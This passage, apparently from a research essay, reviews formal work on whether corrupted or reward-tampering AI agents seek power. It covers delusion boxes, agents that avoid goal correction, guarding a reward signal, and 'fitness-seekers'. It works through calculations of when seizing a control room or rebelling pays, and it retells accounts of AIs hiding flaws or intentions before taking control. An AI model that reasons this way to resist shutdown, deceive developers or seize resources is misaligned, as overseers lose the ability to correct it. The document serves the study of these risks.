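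Another change is to subtract a large enough number from every reward except the one for shutdown, so that all the others become negative. Gunter and colleagues describe an earlier model of an agent that gets a negative reward everywhere except at shutdown, where the reward is zero. That agent shuts itself down as soon as it can. Reshuffling could never do this to an agent with no negative rewards, because it only moves the existing values around. This is also why Krakovna and Kramar assume that rewards are not negative.

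Both the size and the direction of the corruption affect whether an agent takes resources from people. Thorstad observes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but that this gives it little reason to take over the world. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would give an agent such a reason. In catastrophic underweighting, the agent cares far too little about people losing control of their future. In rapid swamping, the agent cares so much about something else that an achievable amount of that thing outweighs people's loss of control.

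Under Benson-Tilsen and Soares's condition, an agent takes resources when the gain is larger than the loss. Underweighting lowers the loss, and swamping raises the gain. Suppose the robot would lose 100 points by stripping the workshop and gain 10 by using the resources elsewhere. It leaves the workshop alone unless underweighting reduces the loss to less than 10 points or swamping raises the gain above 100. Corruption that only halves the loss doesn't change the robot's behaviour. A series of small changes could therefore produce no visible rise in resource-seeking until one of them crosses the threshold.

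Thorstad thinks that known examples of faulty goals fall far short of this threshold, and that many involve very simple systems, whereas a more capable system would understand why a plan was wrong. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. But one reply to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a model would do as an agent, because a model whose goals had changed could still state the objection to a plan.

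Thorstad's objection to counting rearrangements is stronger. Thorstad values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of ways to rearrange these values so that they favour a crime, but it hardly increases the chance that Thorstad's upbringing would have produced a criminal. The same reasoning applies to an agent whose values come from reasonably good training. It offers less reassurance about tampering, because a person who edits a reward function directly can install values that no plausible training would have produced.

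### Goals that partly agree

Corruption may also leave an AI's goal partly aligned with its owner's. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) made some early calculations of this case in *Instrumental convergence*, part of a series of online posts. They put two agents on a small grid, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. The human agent first learns the best policy for each of many reward functions, with no active AI on the grid. The AI then learns the best response to the human agent's fixed behaviour. For every pair of positions, they calculate each agent's POWER, again averaged over many goals.

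When the two agents always have the same rewards, their POWER is the same everywhere, so the correlation between one agent's POWER and the other's is 1. On a grid of nine cells, that correlation was about −0.5 when their rewards were unrelated. Positions that gave one agent more POWER thus tended to give the other less, even though neither could block the other. The correlation in POWER rose with the correlation between their rewards, reaching zero when the rewards had a correlation of about 0.2.

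The larger experiment used a 31-cell maze and unrelated rewards. The table gives the correlation in POWER, first when the agents could share a cell and then when they couldn't.

| Agents | Sharing allowed | Sharing forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Forbidding the agents to share a cell reduced conflict between short-sighted agents, because both did better by keeping apart, but increased it between far-sighted ones. The far-sighted AI had the most POWER where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared quite suddenly when γ rose above about 0.9.

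The calculation produces an intermediate correlation by mixing two extremes. At the threshold of 0.2, the agents have identical rewards a fifth of the time and unrelated rewards the rest of the time. This models a goal that is either intact or completely corrupted, rather than one that has changed slightly, so the threshold doesn't show that a goal can gradually lose most of its agreement with the original before conflict sets in.

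The results also concern conflict between the agents more than how much power the AI seeks. On the nine-cell grid, the AI had more POWER in the centre than in a corner whether or not its rewards matched the human agent's. The match affected whether the human agent gained or lost when the AI moved there. An intact AI and a corrupted one could therefore both seek the centre, with Δ at zero, while only the corrupted one would succeed at the human's expense.

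### How much a random goal predicts

Even if corruption did replace a goal at random, the chance of avoiding shutdown would depend on how we describe the options. In the three-outcome version of Pac-Man, a random goal favours survival two times in three. Thorstad replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has four permanent outcomes in place of death, only two of the six outcomes lie outside it, and the chance that a random goal favours one of those two falls to one in three. If half the intact agents avoided shutdown, Δ changes from +1/6 to −1/6.

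Thorstad sees a dilemma. If agents really would enter Dreamland, designers have a simple way to make them safe. If a sophisticated agent would value all the states in Dreamland about equally, counting states doesn't predict its behaviour, which also undermines the original argument about a single shutdown state. Thorstad is more sympathetic to the second answer. In that case, the bound n/(n+1) is reliable only if the n outcomes differ in ways the agent cares about.

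Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* reaches a similarly cautious conclusion. Its agent assigns a number to each complete way the world could turn out, including which action the agent took. To represent total ignorance of the agent's desires, Gallow draws these numbers independently from distributions that are symmetric around the same mean. In any one-off choice between two options with different expected consequences, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. If the choice is between accepting and avoiding shutdown, the chance of avoidance after a random change of goal is 1/2, so Δ = 1/2 − s. An agent that always accepted shutdown becomes more resistant, and one that always resisted becomes less resistant by the same amount.

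Gallow does find three biases that remain when desires are random. The first favours options that leave less to chance. Suppose two options each have a guaranteed outcome and a third is a coin toss between two other outcomes. The coin toss is worth the average of its two outcomes, so its value is less often extreme and less likely to be the highest of the three. If the values follow a normal distribution, the coin toss is best about 30 percent of the time and each guaranteed option about 35 percent. This bias doesn't clearly favour power, because, as Gallow points out, keeping a novel and disruptive agent alive may leave more to chance than ending its life.

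The second bias is towards preserving one's current desires, and the third is towards acts that allow more choices later. The third comes closest to the results of Turner and colleagues, but having more choices isn't the same as having more resources. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which uses the convergence thesis as supporting evidence, concedes that the size of such biases is an open question.

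The bias towards preserving desires applies to both intact and corrupted agents, but designers have good reason to repair a corrupted goal and little reason to change an intact one. A corrupted agent that wants to keep its goal may therefore seek more resources than an intact agent to protect that goal, even if it needs no more to achieve it. This follows from Gallow's result only if the agent knows that its designers would object to its goal.

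Gallow assumes random desires for the sake of argument, and accepts that an agent trained for a task may well be more likely to want to perform it. The assumption that each desire carries no information about the others is also doubtful because, as Thorstad's snake example illustrates, an agent that values one situation highly will probably value similar situations highly too. So neither the even odds nor the figure of n/(n+1) is a forecast for real corruption.

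### Power that cannot be ranked

Tarsney defends a more positive view. In Tarsney's model, an agent is more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over final outcomes. If one option widens that range in every direction, an agent with random goals is almost certain to choose it. Money, energy and computing power come close to widening the range this way when they make success more likely whatever the goal is. Gallow finds such results uninteresting, since gaining an ability without giving anything up can't make an agent worse off. Tarsney replies that the results also show an agent will make some sacrifice or take some risk to become more powerful.

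Tarsney and Gallow's disagreement over survival depends on whether being shut down counts as the same outcome as staying on but idle. Tarsney suggests that an agent that stays on can get everything shutdown offers by doing nothing, so survival can only add to its options. In Gallow's model, the two outcomes are different, and an agent may prefer to be off. Corrupting the agent's objective could create or remove that preference.

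Tarsney finds that we cannot always rank an agent's options by power. For example, an agent facing ten possible outcomes might have two options. One lets it rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/4 and leaves the rest at 1/12 each. Tarsney calls an agent easy to please if it finds most outcomes nearly as good as possible, and hard to please if it finds most nearly as bad as possible. The table shows the best expected value under each option for an extreme case of each type of agent.

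| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent wants power to prevent the worst outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants power to bring about the best one. Corruption that makes a hard-to-please agent easy to please therefore changes which sort of power it seeks, and we can't always say whether it seeks more or less. The theorems about reshuffled goals don't cover this kind of corruption, because a goal with one good outcome and nine bad ones still has one good outcome after any reshuffle.

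An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for achieving any goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Most agents would therefore pursue it unless they expected to do very well without it or trying would badly set back their goals. The argument supports far fewer predictions about a world where many parties hold some power and none can hope to come close to absolute power.

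A corrupted agent's behavior can be predictable even when the corruption has little effect on it. If the intact agent would also seek absolute power, Δ is close to zero. Δ is large only if the original goal included something that restrained the agent, such as an aversion to power. Tarsney suggests that when we know nothing about an agent's preferences, such an aversion is as likely as an attraction to power. But designers have good reason to include one, so an intact agent is more likely to have it than an agent with a random goal.

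## What does an agent want once it controls its own reward signal?

The theorems about reshuffled goals don't cover an agent that has taken control of its own reward signal, because every outcome in the outside world may then be worth the same to it. Some researchers expect such an agent to become inactive, since it has nothing left to gain. For example, Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a fault in its satellite receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Others expect the agent to gather energy, equipment and influence so that nobody can take the signal away.

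Tampering removes most of the agent's need for resources for production. The agent still needs resources for protection, and often needs more of them, because the people who run it will want to repair it. Whether it acts on that need depends on how far ahead it looks, how it values time spent switched off, and whether it knows of any threat. All of this assumes that the agent wants reward, which Turner disputes.

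### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) starts from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that no computer could run. AIXI weighs every computable explanation of its observations and takes the action with the highest expected value. The paper compares four agents of this kind that value different things. Each has a delusion box between it and the world, which it can program at each step to change what it observes next, including its reward.

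| Agent | What it values | Does it keep using the box? | What changes if others can rewrite its program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it observes, from 0 to 1 | Yes, to set its reward to 1 | It acts like an agent that only wants to survive |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal once, and soon | Yes, to fake the evidence of success | It may look for a safe place before using the box |
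| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its observations correctly | Yes, to feed itself a predictable sequence | It acts much like a survival agent, but blind |
| Knowledge-seeking | Learning about its environment | No | It protects itself, but survival alone does not satisfy it |

The reward-seeking agent turns to the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to this, and r the average reward it expects without the box. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most pr + (1 − p), because the agent might earn the full reward in a world with no box. The box therefore wins, at the latest, when

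p > 1/(2 − r).

The agent needs to be two-thirds sure if it earns 0.5 per step without the box, and 91 percent sure if it earns 0.9. The goal-seeking agent can be much less sure, because each step of delay halves the value of its goal. If reaching the goal takes five steps and faking it takes one, a probability above 1/16 is enough.

At first, none of these agents can die, so they have "nothing to lose" by using the box. Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program. In the case they work through, the program can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always acts the same way and sets its own reward to 0. While the agent has its original program, its best strategy keeps the reward at 1, so it gets 1 exactly as long as its program is intact. A survival agent, whose only aim is to keep its program intact, would score the same at every step. The two agents therefore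 behave identically, and the reward-seeker needs only what keeps its program intact.

An agent may not need many resources to survive. Ring and Orseau suggest that an agent could reach safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and hiding may require very few resources. They also argue that in some environments a survival agent will stop exploring once it considers an untried action too likely to delete its program. Such an agent might never learn that more resources would make it safer.

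An agent also has to detect threats to avoid them. The reward-seeker can replace its reward and leave its other observations intact, but the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to falsify their observations, which keeps them from detecting threats. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent has a stronger incentive to feed its reward function false information when the two have separate sensors, because it can then do so without distorting its own observations.

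Ring and Orseau argue for their claims but don't formally prove them. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, accepts the problem and proposes to avoid it by defining the agent's goal over its learned model of the world instead of over its observations. As an example, Hibbard wants pet dogs that are out of sight, probably resting in the kitchen, to be well, so a false picture of happy dogs would not help. A warehouse robot designed this way would aim to get parcels into the right bay, and a delusion box would only make it harder to tell where they were. Hibbard demonstrates the idea with two simple examples but doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

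### Judging the future by today's goal or tomorrow's

The delusion box changes what an agent observes, but an agent that can edit its own program could also change what it values. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that its willingness to do so depends on how it evaluates its plans. The paper compares three ways of adding up future scores from the agent's utility function, a rule that scores each moment between 0 and 1.

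| Agent | Which utility function scores a future moment | How it expects to choose its future actions | Attitude to changing its own goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one in force at that moment | As it does now | Seeks the change |
| Ignorant | Today's | As it does now | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Today's | As its changed self would | Avoids harmful changes |

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets reward for legal moves and for winning. A fault in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with "return 1". A hedonistic agent types the command, because every later moment then scores 1 and the total reaches its ceiling:

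1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ),

which is 100 when γ is 0.99. A realistic agent leaves its goal alone. Its changed self would no longer try to win, and today's function counts that as a loss. The ignorant agent plans as if it would go on playing the same way whatever it did to its own program, so it may wreck its goal by accident.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues study "realistic" agents, which foresee the effects of self-modification and judge them by their current goal. They prove that under every optimal strategy, such an agent makes only harmless changes to itself. Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal strategy makes no changes. The theorem supports Omohundro's claim that agents will preserve their goals, but only for realistic agents. It also covers only changes to the agent itself, so a realistic chess agent might still alter the chessboard program so that it reports wins that never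 happened.

The hedonistic agent could then resist shutdown or be indifferent to it. In the worst case that Everitt, Filan and colleagues consider, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its score and becomes hard to stop, as some computer viruses already are. In a more benign case, it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. They leave the exact conditions open, but their definitions suggest that the outcome depends on which function the agent uses to score the future. The function "return 1" gives the maximum score to every possible future, including those in which someone switches the agent off or restores its old goal. If the agent judges the future by that function, it has no reason to prevent either. If it still scores each moment by whatever function is in force at the time, restoring the old goal would lower its score, so it has a reason to prevent that change.

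A realistic agent also protects its goal, and will resist its designers if they wrote the goal badly and try to correct it. Agents with uncorrupted objectives may therefore seek some resources for protection too, and corruption accounts only for the difference between how much they seek and how much corrupted agents seek.

### When an agent has a reason to tamper

Everitt and colleagues ask in their later paper which agents have a reason to tamper with their reward. They draw diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has a reason to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its observed reward. In the warehouse, one path runs from the robot's actions through the parcels to its points, and another runs through the scoring rule, so the robot may gain by changing the rule. A path shows only that the motive is possible, but an agent with no such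 path cannot have the motive.

There is an exception when the reward function already gives the maximum in every state, because the agent can't gain by changing it. This is the simplest form of the inertness argument. However, people can still change the function back, and an agent that maximises the reward it will observe has a reason to stop them.

Some designs lack that reason. In a version of the diamond world, the agent starts with a reward function that wrongly favours rocks, and a person on the grid corrects it if the agent comes past. Everitt and colleagues consider several agents in this position:

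- One agent judges the future by its current reward function and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour. It walks around the person and collects rocks.
- Another also uses its current reward function, but plans as if no correction would affect what it does later. It has no reason to avoid the person, and ends up collecting diamonds.
- A third treats the correction as evidence of what its designers intended, and goes to the person as soon as it can.

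So the same faulty goal can lead one agent to resist repair and another to accept it. The third agent's desire for information is dangerous in another way, since it might interrogate people by force to learn what they want.

### What guarding the signal is worth

None of these papers calculates how much an agent would gain by guarding its signal. The following calculation is our own. Suppose tampering gives the agent the maximum reward of 1 at every step. At each step there is a chance h that someone repairs it, switches it off or breaks its equipment, after which it gets nothing. It is still in control after k steps with probability (1−h)ᵏ, so the value of its position is

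V = 1 + γ(1−h) + γ²(1−h)² + … = 1/(1−γ(1−h)).

| Discount factor γ | h = 0.01 | h = 0.001 | h = 0.0001 | h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 91.0 | 500.3 | 909.2 | 1,000 |

Cutting h from 0.01 to 0 nearly doubles the value when γ is 0.99, but adds only about 9 percent when γ is 0.9. A patient agent can therefore still gain a lot from security, even though it can't raise its reward any further.

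A tampered agent also gives up unusually little by spending time on defence. An intact robot that spends a day building a fence delivers no parcels that day. A tampered robot gets its full reward whatever it does, so the main drawback of seeking resources is the risk of provoking a response. Suppose it has one chance to remove the threat for good, and loses control at once if it fails. With h at 0.01, the attempt is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below about 50 percent when γ is 0.99, or about 8 percent when γ is 0.9.

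The main difference between the tampered robot and the intact one is the threat of repair. Suppose the intact robot earns a reward of 0.5 per step from deliveries and has a 0.001 chance per step of a breakdown that ends its work. With γ at 0.99, eliminating this risk would add 4.5 to its value. If tampering raises its reward to 1 and nothing else changes, eliminating the risk would add 9.0, because a breakdown would forfeit twice as much reward per step. But the owner will also notice that parcels have stopped arriving. If attempts at repair raise the risk to 0.01 per step, eliminating it would add 49.7, about eleven times as much as for the intact robot.

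In this example, Δ is therefore positive for resources for protection and negative for resources for production, since the tampered robot has no use for a second trolley. The total could be positive or negative. An intact robot that was already buying trolleys for a growing business might have used more resources than the tampered robot needs for a fence and a spare battery.

### From a camera to a fortress

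Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that an agent could use all available resources just to protect its reward. They summarise the argument in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two theories equally well: its reward matches the number on the box, or it matches the number the camera reads. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so from then on the agent tries to control what the camera reads.

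In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen goes through the assumptions. One is that the agent is at least as good as a person at guessing where its reward comes from. Cohen thinks high performance requires this, and compares it to playing a series of unfamiliar video games for only 50 rounds each, so that the player has to work out quickly what earns points. Another is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and recognizes the value of information. Cohen has designed an agent that violates this assumption, but he expects ordinary progress in the field to produce agents that satisfy it.

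The next assumption is that the agent doesn't start out thinking the camera theory is far less plausible than the box theory. Cohen thinks this fails for an agent that only plays chess. The theory that winning earns reward is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that judges whether the agent has won, so a chess agent would never test the second. For an agent that already has to understand cameras and computers for its work, the camera theory adds little complexity. The agent must also be able to run the experiment without giving up much reward, which Cohen considers very likely for a clever agent with many possible actions.

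Under these four assumptions, the agent would tamper with its reward. The conclusion about resources rests on two further assumptions, that the agent can gain enormous power and that it would beat people in a direct contest. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that such an agent would never stop trying to make its reward more secure, because it could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, that would leave people no energy for things like growing food.

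The interviewer objects that an agent clever enough to take over the world could more easily hack its own reward and stop there. Cohen replies that hacking alone isn't good enough, because the agent would expect people to shut it down the next day. The reply works if the agent cares about the next day and expects people to notice the hack.

The claim that the agent would never stop is weaker. Cohen says that it would act to raise its chance of full reward for the next million years from 1−10⁻⁶ to 1−10⁻⁷. It would do so if the extra security carried no risk, but seizing power is risky. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a hazard of one in a million per step, an all-or-nothing bid for perfect safety is worthwhile only if it fails less than about once in 10,000 attempts. Similarly, Cohen says that when things are going extremely well, the agent would be reluctant to take apart its own computer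 because something might go wrong. That caution should also apply to fighting humanity. The argument that the agent would attempt a takeover is therefore strongest when it believes it is threatened or is nearly certain to win.

### Resources gathered in advance

An agent may have reason to seek resources long before it controls its reward signal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares such an agent to a grizzly bear cub that a trainer teaches tricks by rewarding it with fish. Once grown, the bear realises that it can take the fish from the trainer's hands, and it loses interest in the tricks. Similarly, an AI that understands computers may realise that all its past rewards were high values in some memory location, and that it could write those values itself.

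If people would notice an AI tampering with its reward and switch it off, the AI does better to wait. Bengio and colleagues describe a scenario, which they call speculative, in which the AI hides its intentions while it acquires enough power to tamper safely. It would still need electricity and replacement parts afterward, which might lead it to take control of much of the economy.

The hazard model shows why a plan to tamper changes the agent's incentives even before it tampers. With γ at 0.99 and no hazard, a robot that expects to earn 0.5 per step forever has a position worth 50. If it expects to tamper after 50 steps and earn 1 per step from then on, its position is already worth about 80. It therefore has more to lose from shutdown while it is still delivering parcels with its reward signal intact. A study that compared agents only before and after tampering would miss this, because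 the robot's incentive to seek protection would have risen before the first measurement. The right comparison is with an agent that wants the parcels delivered and has no plan to tamper.

### When the agent does go inert

The case for inertness is clearest when the agent considers only its next reward. With γ at 0, the value of its position is 1 whatever the hazard, so it gains nothing from security. A short horizon is not quite enough to make the agent inert. At γ = 0.9, perfect safety still adds 0.8 to the value of its position, so it will make itself safe if that means giving up very little reward.

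The agent can also end up with no reward left to protect. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker is in this position once it has faked success, because it can reach its goal only once. It needs resources, if any, only before then.

An agent could get a similar effect by altering its sense of time, because the hazard model counts steps on the agent's own clock. Suppose the owner has a 1 percent chance of intervening each hour, and the robot takes one step per hour. If the robot speeds up to 1,000 steps per hour and still discounts per step, the hazard falls to about 0.00001 per step. With γ at 0.99, its value rises from 50.3 to 99.9 without any defences. But a faster clock needs more computing power, and an agent that hardly discounts the future would have reason to keep speeding up.

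Finally, the agent may perceive no threat. Cohen's chess player has no theory in which anyone could switch it off, and the prediction-seeker in its delusion box can't observe anyone approaching. An owner could also remove the threat by credibly promising to keep the reward at its maximum.

Inertness also requires a limit on reward. All the formal models discussed here cap reward at 1 per step or at some other finite maximum. If an agent could write ever larger numbers into its reward signal, it would have a reason to keep doing so and a use for more memory to store them.

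### Whether trained agents want reward

These arguments concern agents that maximise reward, which is how Everitt and colleagues define reinforcement-learning agents. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training need not produce such agents. On this view, reward strengthens whatever thoughts and habits led to it, so a robot that earned points for parcels may come to care about parcels rather than points. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it would reliably choose reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward, as when an agent trained to eat pizza gives up the pizza to get the reward.

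If Turner is right, tampering with the reward signal doesn't immediately change what a trained agent seeks, so Δ starts at zero. Further training could still change what the agent seeks. Suppose the signal is stuck at 1 and the robot keeps learning by a method that strengthens actions according to the reward that follows. If every run has the same length, no action earns more than another, so on average the robot's habits don't change. But if a run ends when someone switches the robot off, longer runs earn more in total, so training would tend to favour whatever kept it running, and the robot could come to protect itself without ever having wanted reward.

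Critics reply that the objection covers too few agents. Turner added a note in 2023 saying that the essay concerns methods that adjust behaviour directly, without a model that predicts the consequences of actions. Some other agents, the kind the formal papers describe, plan by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward, and for them reward is the target.

Another reply, from Bengio and colleagues, is that an agent that understands its training well would be right to conclude that it only needs to control the reward mechanism. But the same training is also consistent with the goal of completing the tasks. Cohen's experiment with the piece of paper has a similar gap. The agent learns from it where its reward comes from, which matters only if the agent already cares about reward.

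In a later essay on TurnTrout, a personal website, Turner withdraws the argument that agents can't come to seek reward because they know nothing about it early in training. Language models have already read about reward by then, so training can strengthen any thoughts they have about seeking it. Turner also gives two more reasons to think reward optimisation is more likely than in 2022. Models may have absorbed the stereotype that clever AIs pursue reward, and it now seems easy to make a model prioritise reward by instructing or training it to.

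Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimiser on its own. The prediction fails if a model trained in the standard way chooses reward over the task more than 70 percent of the time across varied settings and tries to influence the signal itself. Turner cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a model altered its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Cheating on a task, for instance by writing the expected test answers into a program, doesn't count against the prediction, because an agent may do that without caring about the signal. A model's written reasoning isn't conclusive either, because a model that writes that a step will earn more reward may mean only that the step will count as doing well.

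## Do cheaply satisfied or short-sighted goals need fewer resources?

A corrupted agent that does want reward may still need few resources. Suppose tampering leaves one warehouse robot wanting a full score for today and another wanting the largest possible total score for ever. Once today's score is full, the first robot has no use for a second power supply. An agent's demand for resources therefore depends on what it wants and also on other properties of its goal, mainly whether a modest amount satisfies it, how far ahead the agent looks, and how willing it is to gamble.

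Easily satisfied goals, short horizons and caution about gambles can each lower an agent's demand for resources, but none does so reliably. An agent with easily satisfied goals may still seize power if people refuse to satisfy them, or if it is almost certain to succeed. A short horizon can lengthen, and corruption may remove an agent's caution about gambles. Most work on these questions compares one misaligned AI with another, so it doesn't settle whether either would seek more resources than an agent with an uncorrupted objective.

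### Three agents that want to do well in training

In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), Alex Mallen describes a family of misaligned AIs that want reward, reinforcement or selection for its own sake. Mallen thinks training could produce these fitness-seekers because their goals are simple and apply to every task. A schemer, by contrast, does well in training only to further some long-term goal, which takes extra reasoning that training may never require.

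| What the AI wants | How far ahead it looks | How much power it has reason to seek |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | To the end of the current episode | Little in a short episode, possibly a great deal in a long one |
| Return on the action | To the last reward that counts towards its current action | Usually the least, because one action can rarely seize much |
| Influence in deployment | Through the current round of selection or period of use | The most, because total power would prevent anyone from replacing it |

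An episode is a set of actions that share a reward, and it need not match a single conversation. Many conversations that jointly earn one reward form a single episode. If an AI gets a separate reward for checking its own work, the checking is a separate episode.

The return on an action is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. Language models usually get one reward at the end of an episode, so the return on every action is the same as the reward on the episode, and the first two types behave alike. If training rewards actions separately, the returns on different actions can diverge, and a return-seeker chooses each action only for that action's return. Taking over with a single action would be nearly impossible. A return-seeker's actions might still work together, because once one of them gained control of the reward system, rewarding those that had helped would take few resources.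 Mallen isn't very reassured by theoretical arguments that they wouldn't.

The influence-seeker wants to be the AI that does the work in deployment, when people use the trained system, and it will give up reward to stay there. Suppose developers honestly offer an AI full control of its own reward on an isolated computer. A reward-seeker that believes them accepts, even if it expects them to replace it afterwards. An influence-seeker declines because it wants them to keep using it. It therefore mainly needs resources for protection. Some influence-seekers might be content with a minor role, such as reviewing code alongside other AIs, and would need much less.

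### Why the length of an episode matters

Suppose the warehouse robot earns 0.5 points per step from deliveries. It could instead spend 30 steps seizing the control room, earning nothing meanwhile, and then award itself 1 point per step. Over an episode of T steps, deliveries bring 0.5T points and the seizure brings T − 30, so the seizure pays only if the episode lasts more than 60 steps. If the attempt has an 80 percent chance of success and failure leaves the robot with nothing, it pays only when

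0.8 × (T − 30) > 0.5 × T,

which means an episode of more than 80 steps. A robot with a 50-step episode delivers its parcels, while one with a 500-step episode has reason to seize the control room, although both want the same thing. If the reward comes all at once at the end, the robot loses nothing by neglecting deliveries in the meantime, and any episode with time to finish the seizure is long enough.

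Mallen makes the same point about AI companies. An AI that gets its reward after building one training exercise is unlikely to overpower people before the reward arrives. An AI that treats its whole deployment as one episode has far more time. In the later Redwood Research essay *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen suggests giving such AIs smaller jobs, such as improving one part of the training process on a limited budget instead of advancing AI in general, though their work would be less well coordinated. Companies may also accidentally lengthen the episode by training an AI on its real work and rewarding each action for its contribution to the whole deployment. The AI would still want reward on the episode but would have reason to seek more power.

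The horizon can also lengthen because the goal itself changes. An AI that wants reward now has little reason to ensure that it will want reward later, whereas an AI with a long-term goal has reason to preserve and spread that goal. If an AI has both kinds of goal, Mallen thinks the long-term one is more likely to prevail as the AI reflects. Reflection becomes more likely when "reward" stops making sense, for instance when the AI realises that nobody is training it any more. A long-term goal might only need to arise in one running copy of the AI, which could pass it to others through shared notes or memory. Mallen calls this analysis of future systems speculative. If it is right, a short-sighted corrupted agent could begin with a negative Δ and end with a positive one.

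### Goals that a small payment can satisfy

In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), Mallen proposes that developers give an AI nearly everything it wants that they can easily provide, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. The proposal resembles supplying drugs to addicted patients, though Mallen uses hunger as the analogy. Almost anyone would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat, but hunger is compatible with being a good person when food is easy to get.

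Developers could satisfy an AI that wants reward using almost no resources. They could calculate a training update as if the AI had earned full reward, then never use the updated version. Satisfying an AI would take more resources if it insisted on shaping the version that does the company's most important work, or if it wanted reward only as a route to long-term power.

To set the payment, developers would look for one that the AI values as much as, say, a 99 percent chance of the cheap outcome it wants most. The satiation level U is then 0.99. Let t be the AI's trust, the probability it assigns to the developers paying, and p its estimated chance of a successful rebellion. If getting everything it wants is worth 1 and a failed rebellion is worth 0, cooperation is worth U × t and rebellion is worth p. The AI rebels only if

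p > U × t.

With U at 0.99 and t at 0.9, the satiated agent rebels only if its chance of success is above 0.89. An agent that now gets 30 percent of what it wants rebels at any chance above 0.3. Trust matters as much as what is promised, because if t is only 0.3, the satiated agent's threshold also falls to about 0.3 and the promise adds no deterrent.

A failed rebellion may still leave an agent with something of value, which lowers both agents' thresholds for rebelling. If cooperation is worth c and failure is worth f, an agent rebels when p, its estimated chance of success, exceeds (c − f)/(1 − f). With f at 0.2, the satiated agent's threshold falls only from 0.89 to 0.86, but the other agent's falls from 0.3 to 0.125. Because p is the agent's own estimate, an overconfident agent may also rebel when its real chances are poor.

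Mallen gives a case in which satiation could backfire. If 90 percent of an AI's wants take few resources to satisfy and 10 percent are ambitious, then once developers satisfy the first group, the AI has only its ambitious wants left to act on. It then behaves almost as if all its wants were ambitious, except that it could still lose what developers give it if they catch it.

This exception matters because satiation could lead to fewer risky grabs for power but more covert accumulation of it. If cooperation gives the ambitious part nothing, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 to the AI as a whole before satiation and 0.9 × 0.89 = 0.80 afterwards, so an open rebellion needs a much better chance of success to be worthwhile. But satiation does nothing to discourage ways of gaining power that carry no risk of discovery, and the AI no longer spends its effort seeking reward.

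The effect may also wear off. A satiated AI might work less hard, so developers might train it to try harder. Mallen worries that this training could cause "hedonic adaptation", leaving the AI unsatisfied by anything developers could easily give it.

Nobody yet knows how easily current models can be satisfied. Mallen offered the language model Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a $50 donation to charity with a small bonus for good work, and a 90 percent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In two trials, the model reluctantly chose the donation once and declined to choose once, and it generally denied having preferences of this kind. Two trials are too few to show how much it would take to satisfy the model, or whether it has any wants at all.

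### How cheap wants can end in takeover

Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), considers a company that uses human feedback to train one powerful AI, called Alex, on many different difficult tasks, from developing software to writing novels. Alex ends up taking control from people.

Mallen reads this as a story about wants that take few resources to satisfy. Alex wants things such as reward, approval and continued existence, and sometimes deceives its developers to get more of them, for instance by hiding flaws in its work. The developers catch some of this deception and punish it with negative reward. Alex's wants stay the same, but the training favours versions that avoid anything the developers could catch. Each round makes Alex more patient and harder to detect. Eventually it is confident that it can seize permanent control, and it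 does so to secure its reward.

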